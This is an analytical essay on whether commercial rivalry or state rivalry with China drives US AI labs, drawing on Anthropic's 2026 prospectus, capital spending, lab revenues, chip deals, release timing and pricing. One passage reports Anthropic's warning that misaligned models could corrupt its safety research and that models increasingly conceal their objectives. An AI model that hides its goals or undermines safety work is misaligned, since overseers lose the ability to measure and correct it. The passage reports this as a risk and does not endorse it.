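In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or achieving recursive self-improvement, and that the company tells investors it will otherwise lose to its rivals. This is a very clear case of race pressure. Amodei had told the public that recursive self-improvement might make a democratic lead over China permanent, but in the prospectus Anthropic needs it to survive as a business.

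Mowshowitz also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic would not undertake most kinds of pacing alone. The company would let outside evaluators work inside it, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. Either a commercial motive or a "better us than them" belief could explain this position.

The filing mentions China often, but rarely as a rival in a race. *The China Clause*, a newsletter article (Zhou, 2026), groups the China-related disclosures under seven headings. Two concern competition. Anthropic warns that strict Western regulation could let companies in less regulated places innovate and grow faster, and that competitors could copy its models through distillation and launch cheaper products. The other five cover lost customers and markets, a cyberattack that Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-backed group, restrictions on sharing data, disruption to chip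 supplies, and export controls on Anthropic's own models. Zhou describes no disclosure in which Anthropic warns that American security depends on the company moving quickly.

Anthropic told policymakers in May that distillation was eroding the American lead. In its October prospectus, it told investors that distillation could erode what sets its products apart, and mentioned national security as a further concern. Both harms are real if distillation works as Anthropic describes, but the prospectus shows the company's financial interest in the policy much more clearly.

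Anthropic's investor filing does express some national purpose. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company warns that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and commits to working with free societies against this. But the filing describes the US government mostly as a risk to the company. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to permit every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models worldwide, and the company suspended all customer access to them until the restrictions ended. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic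 IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that Anthropic also warns that its views on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

The refusal in February is better evidence about motive than anything in the prospectus, because Anthropic lost a large customer by refusing. A company that cared most about American military power would have agreed to the Pentagon's terms, and a company that wanted only the government's money probably would have too. The refusal may have won Anthropic some goodwill among staff and private customers, but the company warns investors that the dispute could also drive customers away.

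Anthropic's essays and its prospectus differ partly because they are written for different audiences. Investors want to know what could happen to their money, so a prospectus will give more space to customers and competitors than to the fate of democracy, whatever the founders privately care about. The commercial reasons are not necessarily the true ones just because they appear in a legal document.

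### Growth alongside a warning of catastrophe

Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern. It also wants to sell far more of that technology. In a letter quoted on Anthropic's website for the share sale, the founders write that AI could speed up science and bring cures for major diseases within reach "if managed well". On this view, growth is acceptable despite the risks because a company with the right purpose and governance will manage the technology.

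The plan for recursive self-improvement makes this argument harder to defend. Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement that its models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, could corrupt that safety research or the training of their successors. Anthropic adds that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure alignment. The company expects to lose to competitors if it does not automate AI research, but warns that automating it could weaken its control over its models. This conflict would ease if the whole industry paced its development, but Anthropic cannot bring that about by itself.

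American law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and a company that has disclosed a danger is harder to sue when it occurs, so lawyers prefer to list too many risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Counting how often a rival or a country appears in these filings would mostly measure how thorough the lawyers were.

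Legal caution cannot be the whole explanation, since other companies do not usually warn that their product might end humanity, and Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Mowshowitz thinks the filing, if anything, understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, because the company wants to sound normal to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else.

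### SpaceX's prospectus and xAI

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, published its S-1 in May 2026 and went public in June. Its stated reason for urgency differs from Anthropic's. SpaceX ties progress in AI to its mission in space and argues that demand for computing will outgrow the electricity available on Earth. It compares America with China, where electricity generation has been growing about twice as fast. SpaceX plans to put data centres into orbit. *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (Swift, 2026) describes this plan and a long list of legal risks from xAI's chatbot, Grok. One risk, The Jerusalem Post reported, is that the company could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's tools.

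SpaceX tells investors in its amended filing, the *S-1/A*, that Musk's special shares will let him elect a majority of the board. This gives him much of the control at SpaceX that Brockman and Sutskever refused him at OpenAI in 2017.

The filing also revealed a deal in which Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, and SpaceX said it would look for similar customers, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). The deal fits poorly with a race for supremacy between labs. If Musk had wanted above all for xAI to reach AGI first, he would have had good reason to keep scarce chips from a stronger competitor. He may have had more chips than xAI could use, but renting out the surplus still helped a rival in exchange for revenue.

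## What do spending, financing and revenue show?

SpaceX's rental deal with Anthropic is a small part of a wider building programme. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, had about $410 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. The table shows how the companies' forecasts for 2026 grew during the year, using figures from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

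| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

AI accounts for most of the growth in this spending, though some of the money goes to other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. In the third quarter, the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

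The companies' combined spending forecast barely changed between July and October, although the heads of several labs, including Google's, called in September for slower development. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Microsoft cut its forecast by the same amount, but only because other companies delivered capacity late. When shortages like this limit spending, the forecasts may not show whether a company's motives have changed.

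Together with Oracle, the four have also promised to spend more than $3 trillion on leases, construction, energy and equipment. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta's is over $800 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026). Some of the leases last for decades, so the total doesn't show how much the companies will spend in any one year.

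### Revenue and losses at two labs

Without advertising businesses on the scale of Google's and Meta's, Anthropic and OpenAI have to find the money from customers, investors and lenders.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth over the second quarter | About 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
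| Latest fundraising | $81.3 billion from its November share sale | Seeking up to $20 billion |
| Origin of the figures | Securities filings and the share sale | Press reports, partly of what OpenAI told investors |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of these sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026).

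Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blames computing power bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also booked a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was a non-cash loss from the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

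OpenAI's position has worsened since September. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and about 20% below the company's expectations. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, though a source told Fortune that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, and OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates the figure. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company gave a figure $20 billion lower than the one it gave investors a month earlier.

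According to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. The company now aims for the first half of 2027. It has also cut the amount it wants to raise privately and lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Weak sales would have been a good reason to wait even if Altman had no safety concerns. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale, and Karpf infers that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Amodei could reply that a lab needs capital to stay at the frontier, whatever its goals.

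### How the companies finance one another

The same few companies often act as each other's investors, suppliers and customers. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Nvidia-powered computing from Microsoft. In October 2025, the chip designer AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI bought AMD's chips.

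Amazon and Google, which The State of AI names as Anthropic's two largest backers, also supply it with computing power and sell its models to their cloud customers. Outside lenders take part through companies created for a single deal. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, describes one such company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company owes about $35 billion, and Broadcom, which makes the chips with Google, guarantees $29 billion of that debt. Forkast puts Anthropic's chip-lease debt at $71 billion, perhaps because it also counts a second, $36 billion deal that was still preliminary.

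Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, because a supplier's investment may come back to it as an order. But they do not account for Anthropic's sales. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue was $26.3 billion from customers who pay by use and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Some of those customers may be start-ups that depend on investors' money, in which case a fall in investment would reduce Anthropic's revenue too.

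The deals also give companies that don't build frontier models a stake in the labs' growth. If Anthropic stopped growing and could not pay its leases, Broadcom would have to cover much of the debt. A joint project that merged the labs would inherit these contracts and have to pay the suppliers and lenders.

But Google, like SpaceX, is supplying chips to a competitor of its own lab, which fits poorly with a winner-take-all race. Anthropic's rented capacity includes part of Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model, according to SpaceX's prospectus as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Anthropic will pay nearly $45 billion by May 2029 if the contract runs to term, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Rent for those 90 days comes to less than $4 billion. Musk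 can therefore take the chips back fairly quickly if he comes to value them more than the rent.

### What Anthropic's contracts reward

Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure. At the latest quarter's rate, its revenue would be $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. That comparison is not very informative, because the payments stretch to 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives enough of the payment schedule to calculate yearly averages.

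| Period | Commitments | Average per year | Share of current annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion | 103% |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion | 171% |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion | $30 billion | 44% |

If Anthropic's revenue stayed flat, these commitments would exceed it by $48 billion a year from late 2027, before staff costs. For the commitments to take up half of its revenue, Anthropic would need about $232 billion a year, 3.4 times the current rate. It would get there in less than a year if revenue grew 47% a quarter, and in a little over three years at 10% a quarter. The contracts give Anthropic a reason to grow quickly, but it could reach that level with much slower growth than it has had so far.

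Some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it does not use it, so after signing them, the company would save little money by slowing down and would lose sales. It attributes its revenue growth to new models and products, so a long gap between releases could leave it paying for idle chips. This makes a sudden slowdown more expensive than a planned one. A pacing agreement that let the labs keep selling their existing models would do less financial damage.

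Investors expect more growth than the contracts require. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion implied revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the current rate. Anthropic later aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion at its stock market debut, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By early December its shares were trading 45% above their initial price.

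The ratio of commitments to revenue does not show that Anthropic is close to insolvency. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale. About $213.8 billion of the commitments come from contracts that Anthropic may be able to end or that depend on unmet conditions. It might also be able to rent out capacity it does not need, as SpaceX has done. However, the total excludes an estimated $150–175 billion for computing arrangements without fixed sums.

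The ratio also doesn't show why Anthropic signed the contracts. A company would sign them if it expected customers to want more computing, or if it feared a rival would buy the capacity first. Whatever the reason, the contracts give Anthropic a commercial motive to move quickly in the future, as the need for capital did for OpenAI in 2017.

### Public money

Governments support AI companies through subsidies and state investment, which lower their costs, and through procurement, which pays for their products. Governments also fund public research computing, but it mainly serves universities and smaller firms, so it does less to speed up the leading labs. The table lists some of the largest programmes. The amounts cover different periods, and the chip programmes support far more than AI.

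| | Subsidy and state investment | Procurement | Research computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion for chip manufacturing under a 2022 law | Pentagon contracts of up to $200 million each with four labs, signed in July 2025 | A pilot since 2024; a task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full programme |
| China | A chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) from 2024 and an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) from 2025 | Purchases by ministries, provinces and the army, with no reliable total | State-backed computing centres, and local vouchers towards the cost of renting capacity |
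| European Union | A 2025 plan to raise €200 billion, about €150 billion of it from private investors | Mostly left to member states | About €10 billion for supercomputers and "AI factories" from 2021 to 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Up to £500 million for a unit that backs British AI companies | Agreements with labs that set no sums | A £750 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, and a planned twentyfold expansion of public AI computing by 2030 |

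The four American technology companies are spending about $2 billion a day in 2026. About half a day of that spending would pay for the Edinburgh supercomputer, and less than three weeks would cover the American chip grants, which the government pays out over several years. Government purchases are also small compared with the labs' other sales. A $200 million Pentagon contract, if paid in full, would equal about 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

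The Chinese state pays for a much larger share of its country's AI investment. Analysts at Bank of America estimated that China's capital expenditure on AI would reach as much as $98 billion in 2025, including about $56 billion from the government and $24 billion from large internet companies. If they were right, China's total for 2025 was less than half of what Amazon alone planned to spend in 2026. The estimate is uncertain because Chinese public money passes through many funds and local governments. Some of these care more about jobs and local industry than about leading the world in AI.

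Public budgets also understate what governments contribute. They leave out secret military programmes and rarely show the revenue American states lose by exempting data-centre equipment from sales tax. Even if these omitted amounts were large, private companies would still be paying for most of the American build-up.

### Expected profit, fear of displacement or national strategy?

Expected profit explains much of the spending. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48% from a year earlier to $33.2 billion in the September quarter, and Anthropic is paying extra to get computing capacity at short notice. Both suggest that customers want more than the companies can supply. Expected profit explains OpenAI's spending less directly, because its operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. Its investors must be counting on profits that are years away, and almost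 any spending looks reasonable if the hoped-for profits are large enough.

Executives have also told investors that they fear spending too little. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He added that Google could use the data centres for other purposes if it built too many. The same month Zuckerberg told Meta's investors that he would rather build capacity too early than too late. In September 2025 he said in an interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of spending too little was higher.

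Suppose building too much would waste $200 billion and building too little would cost $1 trillion in lost business. A company should then build whenever it thinks the chance of needing the capacity is above one in six. Executives who want to spend can use this argument to defend almost any budget by assuming a large enough loss. Neither Pichai nor Zuckerberg gave investors an estimate of that loss.

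Fear of losing an existing business differs from ordinary hope of profit because it depends on a rival. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less than a newcomer from an invention that would replace its own product. A hypothetical search company earns $100 billion a year. An AI assistant would earn $110 billion a year but would replace the search engine and cost $30 billion a year to run. With no rival, the company should not launch the assistant, because it would spend $30 billion a year to bring in an extra $10 billion.

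Now suppose a rival will launch an assistant whatever the search company does. The company would keep $40 billion of its earnings if it did nothing and $80 billion if it launched its own assistant. Launching now brings in an extra $40 billion and costs $30 billion, so the company goes ahead. It ends up with $50 billion after costs, half of what it earned before. The company and its customers might still benefit from AI in other ways. But the company would stop this kind of spending if the rival credibly agreed not to launch, while it would keep spending on products that would be profitable even without rivals.

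Alphabet's results in October 2026 fit this account. Its advertising revenue, including from search, grew at its slowest rate in five quarters, yet the company kept its spending forecast. Its market value then fell by almost $500 billion, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). If Alphabet were simply following its investors' mood, it would have cut its budget, whereas worry about AI replacing search would give it a reason to keep building when advertising weakens. However, advertising may have slowed for other reasons, and Alphabet's founders can ignore a falling share price because they hold a majority of the votes.

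Investors seem to want growth from AI without the cost. They sold AI shares in September when the labs talked of slowing down, and in October they sold Amazon's shares over its AI spending, according to Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*. Alphabet and Amazon can disappoint investors for a while because they earn so much from other businesses, but OpenAI cannot, because it needs outside money to cover its losses.

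Fear of displacement originally fit Google much better as a motive than it fit OpenAI or Anthropic, which had no older business to protect. Both labs now have tens of billions of dollars in yearly sales that they could lose to a competitor with a better model.

National strategy explains the size of American spending less well. Pichai and Zuckerberg did not mention China when they warned about underinvesting. American companies already have far more computing capacity than Chinese ones, so they would not need to increase their spending by three-quarters in a year just to stay ahead. They also expect to own what they build and profit from it. National strategy better explains why the government has made building easier.

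### Does cheap capital already reflect state rivalry?

A government can pursue a national strategy without paying for it directly. President Trump announced Stargate at the White House. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, on the same day he published the AI Action Plan, which calls for global dominance. A tax law passed that month lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. If rivalry with China motivated this support, geopolitics may influence private spending more than executives' statements suggest.

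The timing limits how much these measures can explain. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies had already spent about $250 billion in 2024, before any of the measures. The tax change also saves companies too little to explain why spending rose by more than 60% in 2025. At a tax rate of 21% and a discount rate of 8%, deducting the cost of a $100 server immediately instead of evenly over five years saves a company about $3 or $4.

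The government also declined to make capital much cheaper. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help finance AI chips, but she soon withdrew the suggestion. Sacks replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other American companies would replace any that failed. His answer suggests that the White House wanted the country to lead but did not mind which company did. The guarantee for Anthropic's leased chips came from Broadcom, which profits from making them.

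Lenders may still expect a government rescue. Martin cites a projection that AI capital expenditure could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, and investors might reasonably expect a government to step in if spending on that scale began to collapse during a contest with China. That expectation would make borrowing cheaper for the labs without appearing in any budget, but nobody has measured by how much. Investors could also hold it without the rivalry, because governments rescue industries to protect jobs and banks too.

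Faster permits may matter more than cheap financing. Where companies are waiting for power and buildings, a faster permit lets them spend money they already want to spend. Commercial demand can then determine how much they try to build, while officials worried about China influence how quickly they can build it. If that worry faded and permitting slowed, construction could slow too, even if companies still wanted as much capacity.

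## Which rivals do the US labs react to?

American labs have reacted most visibly to one another. Google hurried to respond when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and three years later OpenAI hurried to respond to Google's Gemini 3. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is the clearest case of a Chinese lab provoking a response. R1 seems to have affected what OpenAI gave away more than it affected when OpenAI launched its next model.

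### Two code reds

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within three weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" because chatbots could replace search engines. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology. Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in its first advertisement, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

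Pichai has since said that Google might have launched a chatbot a few months later "in a different world", but that its system still had many problems when ChatGPT came out. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, quotes these remarks and describes how OpenAI later came to react to Google. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and put it into its search engine faster than any earlier model. On 1 December, Altman declared his own code red, the highest of OpenAI's three alert levels according to Oreskovic (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later.

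Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman told staff in a memo that he wanted a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and was delaying work on advertising and autonomous agents. Advertising would have brought in money, and agents are arguably closer to AGI than a better chatbot is. Altman prioritized keeping ChatGPT's users over both, which suggests that he was mainly defending OpenAI's market position.

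The code red may have been less dramatic than it sounds. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had declared code reds before to focus staff on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Altman also wrote in his memo that a model due the following week already beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI must therefore have done most of the work on that model before the code red, which could at most have changed its launch date and finishing touches.

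### DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests, cost far less to use, and came with open weights. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Altman wrote on X that it was invigorating to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman said that OpenAI's o3-mini model would ship in about two weeks. It launched on schedule on 31 January, so the timing isn't evidence that OpenAI was reacting to R1.

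Other OpenAI decisions look more like reactions to DeepSeek. On 23 January 2025, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini. In February, OpenAI began to show users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as DeepSeek did with its own model. Altman also said OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and in August the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Each change made OpenAI's products more like DeepSeek's, though OpenAI may already have been considering some of them.

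The other American companies responded in line with their business interests. Meta, then the leading American developer of open-weight models, reportedly set up several teams to study how DeepSeek had cut its costs. Microsoft began offering R1 to its cloud customers within ten days of its release, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had seen the model mainly as a threat to the United States. Amodei, whose company sells access to its models, asked for tighter export controls.

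The next comparable shock came on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash five days later, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 eight days after K3. Opus 5 ranked first on a widely used index that combines many benchmarks. Training a frontier model takes longer than eight days, so K3 could have affected only the timing of Opus 5's launch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) mentions speculation that American labs keep finished models in reserve to answer a competitor, but finds no public evidence that they do.

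K3 also put less pressure on American labs than its scores suggested. Within days, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Customers who could not subscribe had to wait, stay with an American lab, or find another company to run the model once Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

### How many close launches are coincidences?

The table lists some of the most prominent releases from November 2022 to early December 2026, along with any major launch by a rival within three days of each one.

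| Date | Release | Rival launch within three days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | None |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Anthropic's first public Claude, same day |
| 6 December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 (Google) | None |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | New Gemini models at Google's developer conference, 14 May |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek) | Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, same day |
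| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 27 February |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 (Google) | xAI's Grok 4.1, 17 November |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | None |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, same day |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Preview of DeepSeek's V4, 24 April |
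| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | xAI's Grok 4.5, 8 July; Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, 19 July |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, 21 July |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September; Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2 September |
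| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, same day; xAI's Grok 4.7, 21 September |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), to selected users | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 September; OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 September |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 (OpenAI) | Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 19 November |

Labs now release models so often that many launches would fall close together even if every lab ignored the others. The press still often calls such launches duels. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) used the word for the two February releases.

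Between 1 January and 5 December 2026, five of OpenAI's eight main launches were within two days of a launch by Anthropic or Google. By a rough calculation, about 2.4 would have been that close if OpenAI had picked weekdays at random, since 72 of the period's 242 weekdays (about 30%) were within two days of a launch by either rival. The next table gives the same comparison for three labs, and for launches by nine Chinese developers. It includes releases to selected users and leaves out Google's small open-weight models.

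| Lab | Main launches in 2026 | Close to one of the other two labs | Expected by chance | Close to a Chinese launch | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 5 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Anthropic | 13 | 4 | 2.8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Google | 7 | 3 | 2.0 | 3 | 2.6 |

The three labs' launches were somewhat closer to one another than chance predicts, while their distance from Chinese launches was about what chance predicts. OpenAI's figure is the most striking, but random dates would produce five or more close launches about 6% of the time. A different window or list of models would also change the numbers. One of Anthropic's six close matches with Chinese developers was the launch of Claude Opus 4.8 a day before the start-up StepFun released a small model that was unlikely to worry Anthropic.

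Most of the American launches that fell close together came in September, when the labs were all releasing models quickly. Half of that month's weekdays were within two days of a launch by Anthropic or Google, so an OpenAI launch on a random September weekday would have had a 50% chance of looking like a response. All three of OpenAI's launches that month were within two days of a launch by one of these rivals.

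Government decisions can also cause releases to cluster. The newsletter codingwithroby counted five frontier models that launched or returned between 1 and 16 July 2026. They included Claude Fable 5, which returned after the government's restrictions ended, and GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had first released only to a limited group at the government's request.

A launch close to a rival's is better evidence of a reaction if the rival had announced its date in advance. Google announced the date of its May 2024 developer conference two months ahead. OpenAI then scheduled the launch of GPT-4o for the day before the conference, and announced its own event only three days ahead. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to pre-empt Google.

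### Price cuts

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI cut their prices for business customers within hours of each other. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, reports that both companies said they were passing efficiency savings on to customers. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, called the cuts a price war that was reducing the labs' ability to profit.

Both explanations can be true. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, which is equivalent to about 34% over 60 days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5, and the company says it costs about 40% less to run. Opus 5.5 is also the better model, so the price of a fixed level of performance fell by more than 40%.

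Even if prices matched the trend exactly, rivals could still have influenced them. If the trend is based on what customers pay, it already includes any price cuts that labs made to compete. Falling costs also don't force a company to charge less. In a textbook model with straight-line demand, a monopolist passes on half of any saving, while companies in perfect competition pass on all of it. So when labs pass savings on to customers, competition is probably one reason.

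Price levels are better evidence than price cuts of which rivals the US labs react to. The table shows list prices per million input and output tokens from DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), which tracks new models.

| Type of model | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September: $10 / $50 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September: $10 / $50 |
| Middle | GPT-6 Sol, 22 September: $2 / $10 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 28 September: $2 / $10 |
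| Small | GPT-6 Luna, 22 September: $0.10 / $0.50 | Claude Haiku 5.5, 7 October: $0.10 / $0.50 for shorter prompts |

Different companies' models are unlikely to cost exactly the same to run, so matching prices suggest that the labs react to each other. At the top of the range, OpenAI chose the price that Anthropic was already charging. At the bottom, Anthropic followed OpenAI two weeks later and charged the same, although prompts of more than 100,000 tokens cost five times as much. Google's introductory price for Gemini 4 Argon was also $2 and $10. Some of the matches may be accidental, because companies like round numbers. Customers' bills also differ, because one model may use more tokens than another for the same task.

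Chinese labs probably have the most influence on US labs' cheapest models. In August and September, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and DeepSeek released small open-weight models that cost $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.50 to $0.60 per million written. OpenAI's small model then cost $0.20 and $1.20. Its replacement, Luna, cost less than both Chinese models per token read and no more per token written. Nolan also mentions competition from cheap open-weight models as a reason for the September cuts.

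This pressure is commercial, even though some of the competitors are Chinese, because an American open-weight model at the same price would affect OpenAI's sales in much the same way. Analytics Vidhya's *July 2026 AI Releases* argues that labs were competing less on having the most capable model than on offering the right model for a job at the right price. If so, a national lead at the frontier would not protect a lab from losing customers to cheap models.

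### Bidding for researchers

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed developers, many of whom were turning to Chinese open-weight models. Mark Zuckerberg responded by paying to recruit talent from other companies. In June, Meta agreed to invest about $14 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence lab. Chinese competition may have contributed to Zuckerberg's alarm, but he recruited mostly from American companies.

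Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He had an interest in making Meta look desperate, and Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, denied that the three had received such bonuses. Still, Bloomberg reported that Meta gave Ruoming Pang, who had led a team building AI models at Apple, a pay package worth more than $200 million over several years.

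After the departures from OpenAI, Chen told staff that it felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something, and that the company was reviewing its pay. In August 2025, OpenAI reportedly gave about 1,000 employees special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars. Amodei said that Anthropic would not make individual counteroffers to people Meta approached, because he thought it unfair to pay colleagues at the same level differently.

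Chen's reaction fits competition between companies much better than it fits fear of China, since a researcher who moves from one American lab to another still works in the United States. But these moves do not show that the labs are indifferent to China. Visas, language and family ties make it harder to recruit from Chinese labs, so American companies would mostly hire from one another even if DeepSeek worried them more than OpenAI did.

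Researchers also move for reasons other than pay. SignalFire, an investment firm that analyses employment data, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Some may have preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, and others may have expected its shares to rise faster. Goldman reports that dozens of OpenAI's top researchers had left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Two of Thinking Machines' co-founders returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

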